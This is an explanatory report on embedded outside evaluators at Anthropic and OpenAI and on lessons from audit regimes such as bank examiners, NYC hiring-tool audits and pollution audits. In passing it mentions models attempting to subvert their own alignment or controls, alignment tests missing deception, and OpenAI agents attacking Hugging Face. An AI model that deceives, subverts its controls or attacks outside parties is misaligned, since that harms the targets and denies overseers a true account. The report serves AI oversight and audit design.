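Two of the signatories had already given outsiders access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators who work inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised such evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The article also says Anthropic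 encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's scope is the best documented, so it makes the clearest comparison.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
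| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves contacts in advance; Apollo can ask for more |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can dispute redactions in public | Two reports, which can explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

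Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo calls the right to explain its own limits publicly an essential part of the deal. The blogger thezvi quotes the detailed terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. These claims are narrow enough for evidence to count against them. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

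Apollo's terms allow it to publish what an employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a reviewer at the bank told an auditor that managers had asked the team to dismiss borderline flags when the queue was long. Under similar terms, the auditor could publish this only after finding the pattern in the log or getting the bank to confirm it. If the auditor couldn't find the pattern and the bank refused to confirm it, the auditor could disclose the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the reviewer had said.

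The other three assessments are narrower or serve a different purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. thezvi reports that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares this arrangement to contract work.

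Critics have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values conversations with employees because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

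For a compliance loop, scope is the bigger difference. thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a compliance auditor's main task. METR, by contrast, can publish its views on Anthropic's practices. Transluce's work does test part of OpenAI's loop by checking the quality of the company's own tests, and METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement for another review of the monitoring system.

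METR's position is the exception even at Anthropic. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

The terms improved during 2026. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood published only a broad summary of a 61-page report and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, but by November Apollo could. Private contracts set these terms, however, so OpenAI or Anthropic could offer worse ones next time. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control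 on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

### When the audited company chooses the auditor

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is probably that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor who depends on the fee has a reason to be lenient.

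METR avoids the second problem. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But METR acknowledges that the companies have given it access to models and free usage. It needs that access to evaluate the models, so a company could put pressure on METR by threatening to withdraw it.

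Faculty, another evaluator working with Anthropic, has closer ties to it. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty may do excellent work, but readers of its findings should know that its parent company has a large commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

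New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is a documented case of what can go wrong with outside audits. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio. It bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

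Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 study *Null Compliance* and found only 18 published audits. Some of the other 373 may not have used such a tool, some may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition, and some may have disliked their results. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, and so can't tell who broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. *Auditing Work*, a 2024 study by Lara Groves and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 16 people working in or around these audits. The law left key terms unclear, including what makes an auditor independent, so auditors, vendors and employers defined them in practice.

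Payment by the companies being certified has caused more direct failures in privacy certification. TRUSTe sold seals to websites that met its privacy standards. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, probably because dubious sites had more to gain from buying it. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

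### Ways to make auditors more independent

An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that changing who chooses and pays the auditor changes what the auditor reports. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year trial with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people remeasure some of the pollution. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants in this group then polluted less.

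The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether assignment, payment or remeasurement mattered most. Auditing an AI system would also be harder than remeasuring emissions from the same chimney, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a reply was personal advice. Random assignment also needs a large pool of interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can currently examine a frontier model. Central payment looks easier to copy, since a regulator could charge every bank a levy and pay the auditors itself.

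Public oversight means that someone inspects the auditors. After the accounting scandal at Enron, the United States created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. An equivalent for AI could reread a sample of each auditor's cases and publish the auditor's error rates. The overseer needs checking as well. A New York City agency reviewed 32 companies under Local Law 144 and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's staff examined the same companies and reported in December 2025 that they had found at least 17 potential cases.

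Rotation limits how long an auditor can grow comfortable with one client, but it also discards what the auditor has learned, which is a serious loss here. METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and a newcomer would need months to learn the same systems. The Indian Express reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but leave fewer auditors to rotate. A reasonable compromise would be for the bank to keep its audit firm for several years but change the people who reread the bank's conversations.

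A duty to publish seems the least burdensome of these measures, provided it covers gaps as well as results. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. This lets readers judge how much a gap matters. New York's law would work better if it also required employers without an audit to say so and explain why.

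### When the auditor uses an automated judge

Auditors face the same shortage of time as the bank's reviewers. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the agents' behaviour. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators at least disclosed this, so readers could discount the findings accordingly.

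Suppose the bank's auditor runs a second judge over the 96,000 conversations that the bank's judge didn't flag. About 510 of them contain violations. If the auditor's judge also has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and its errors are independent of the first judge's, it will flag about 410 violations and 1,910 compliant conversations. An auditor who reported all 2,320 as missed violations would overstate the number of violations more than fourfold. The auditor is more likely to understate the number if both judges come from the same model family, because they may miss the same violations. If the auditor's judge caught only a fifth of the 510, the auditor could wrongly conclude that the remaining conversations were compliant.

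Certification bodies have begun to automate as well. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, keeps a public registry where cloud providers post questionnaires about their own security. In 2025 it introduced Valid-AI-ted, which uses a language model to grade the answers and awards a badge to those that pass. This improves on a registry of ungraded answers, and a program can apply the same criteria to every provider. But the model grades only what a company writes about its controls, so a well-written answer about a backup system that failed last week can still earn full marks.

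At its launch, the service let non-members revise and resubmit a questionnaire up to ten times for one fee, and members as often as they liked. Feedback helps honest companies fix real gaps, but it also helps others find wording that the model accepts. If the model wrongly passes an inadequate questionnaire 10% of the time, and its errors are independent across attempts, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts won't be independent, so the true figure could be lower, or higher if the feedback points to the missing phrases. A certifier can check for wrongful passes by having people inspect a random sample of the companies that passed, including some that needed many attempts.

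An auditor's judge therefore needs checking against human labels, just as the bank's does. People who neither built the judge nor sell the audit should do the labelling. The body that oversees auditors is the natural choice to organise the labelling, and it should keep the labelled cases hidden from both the auditor and the bank.
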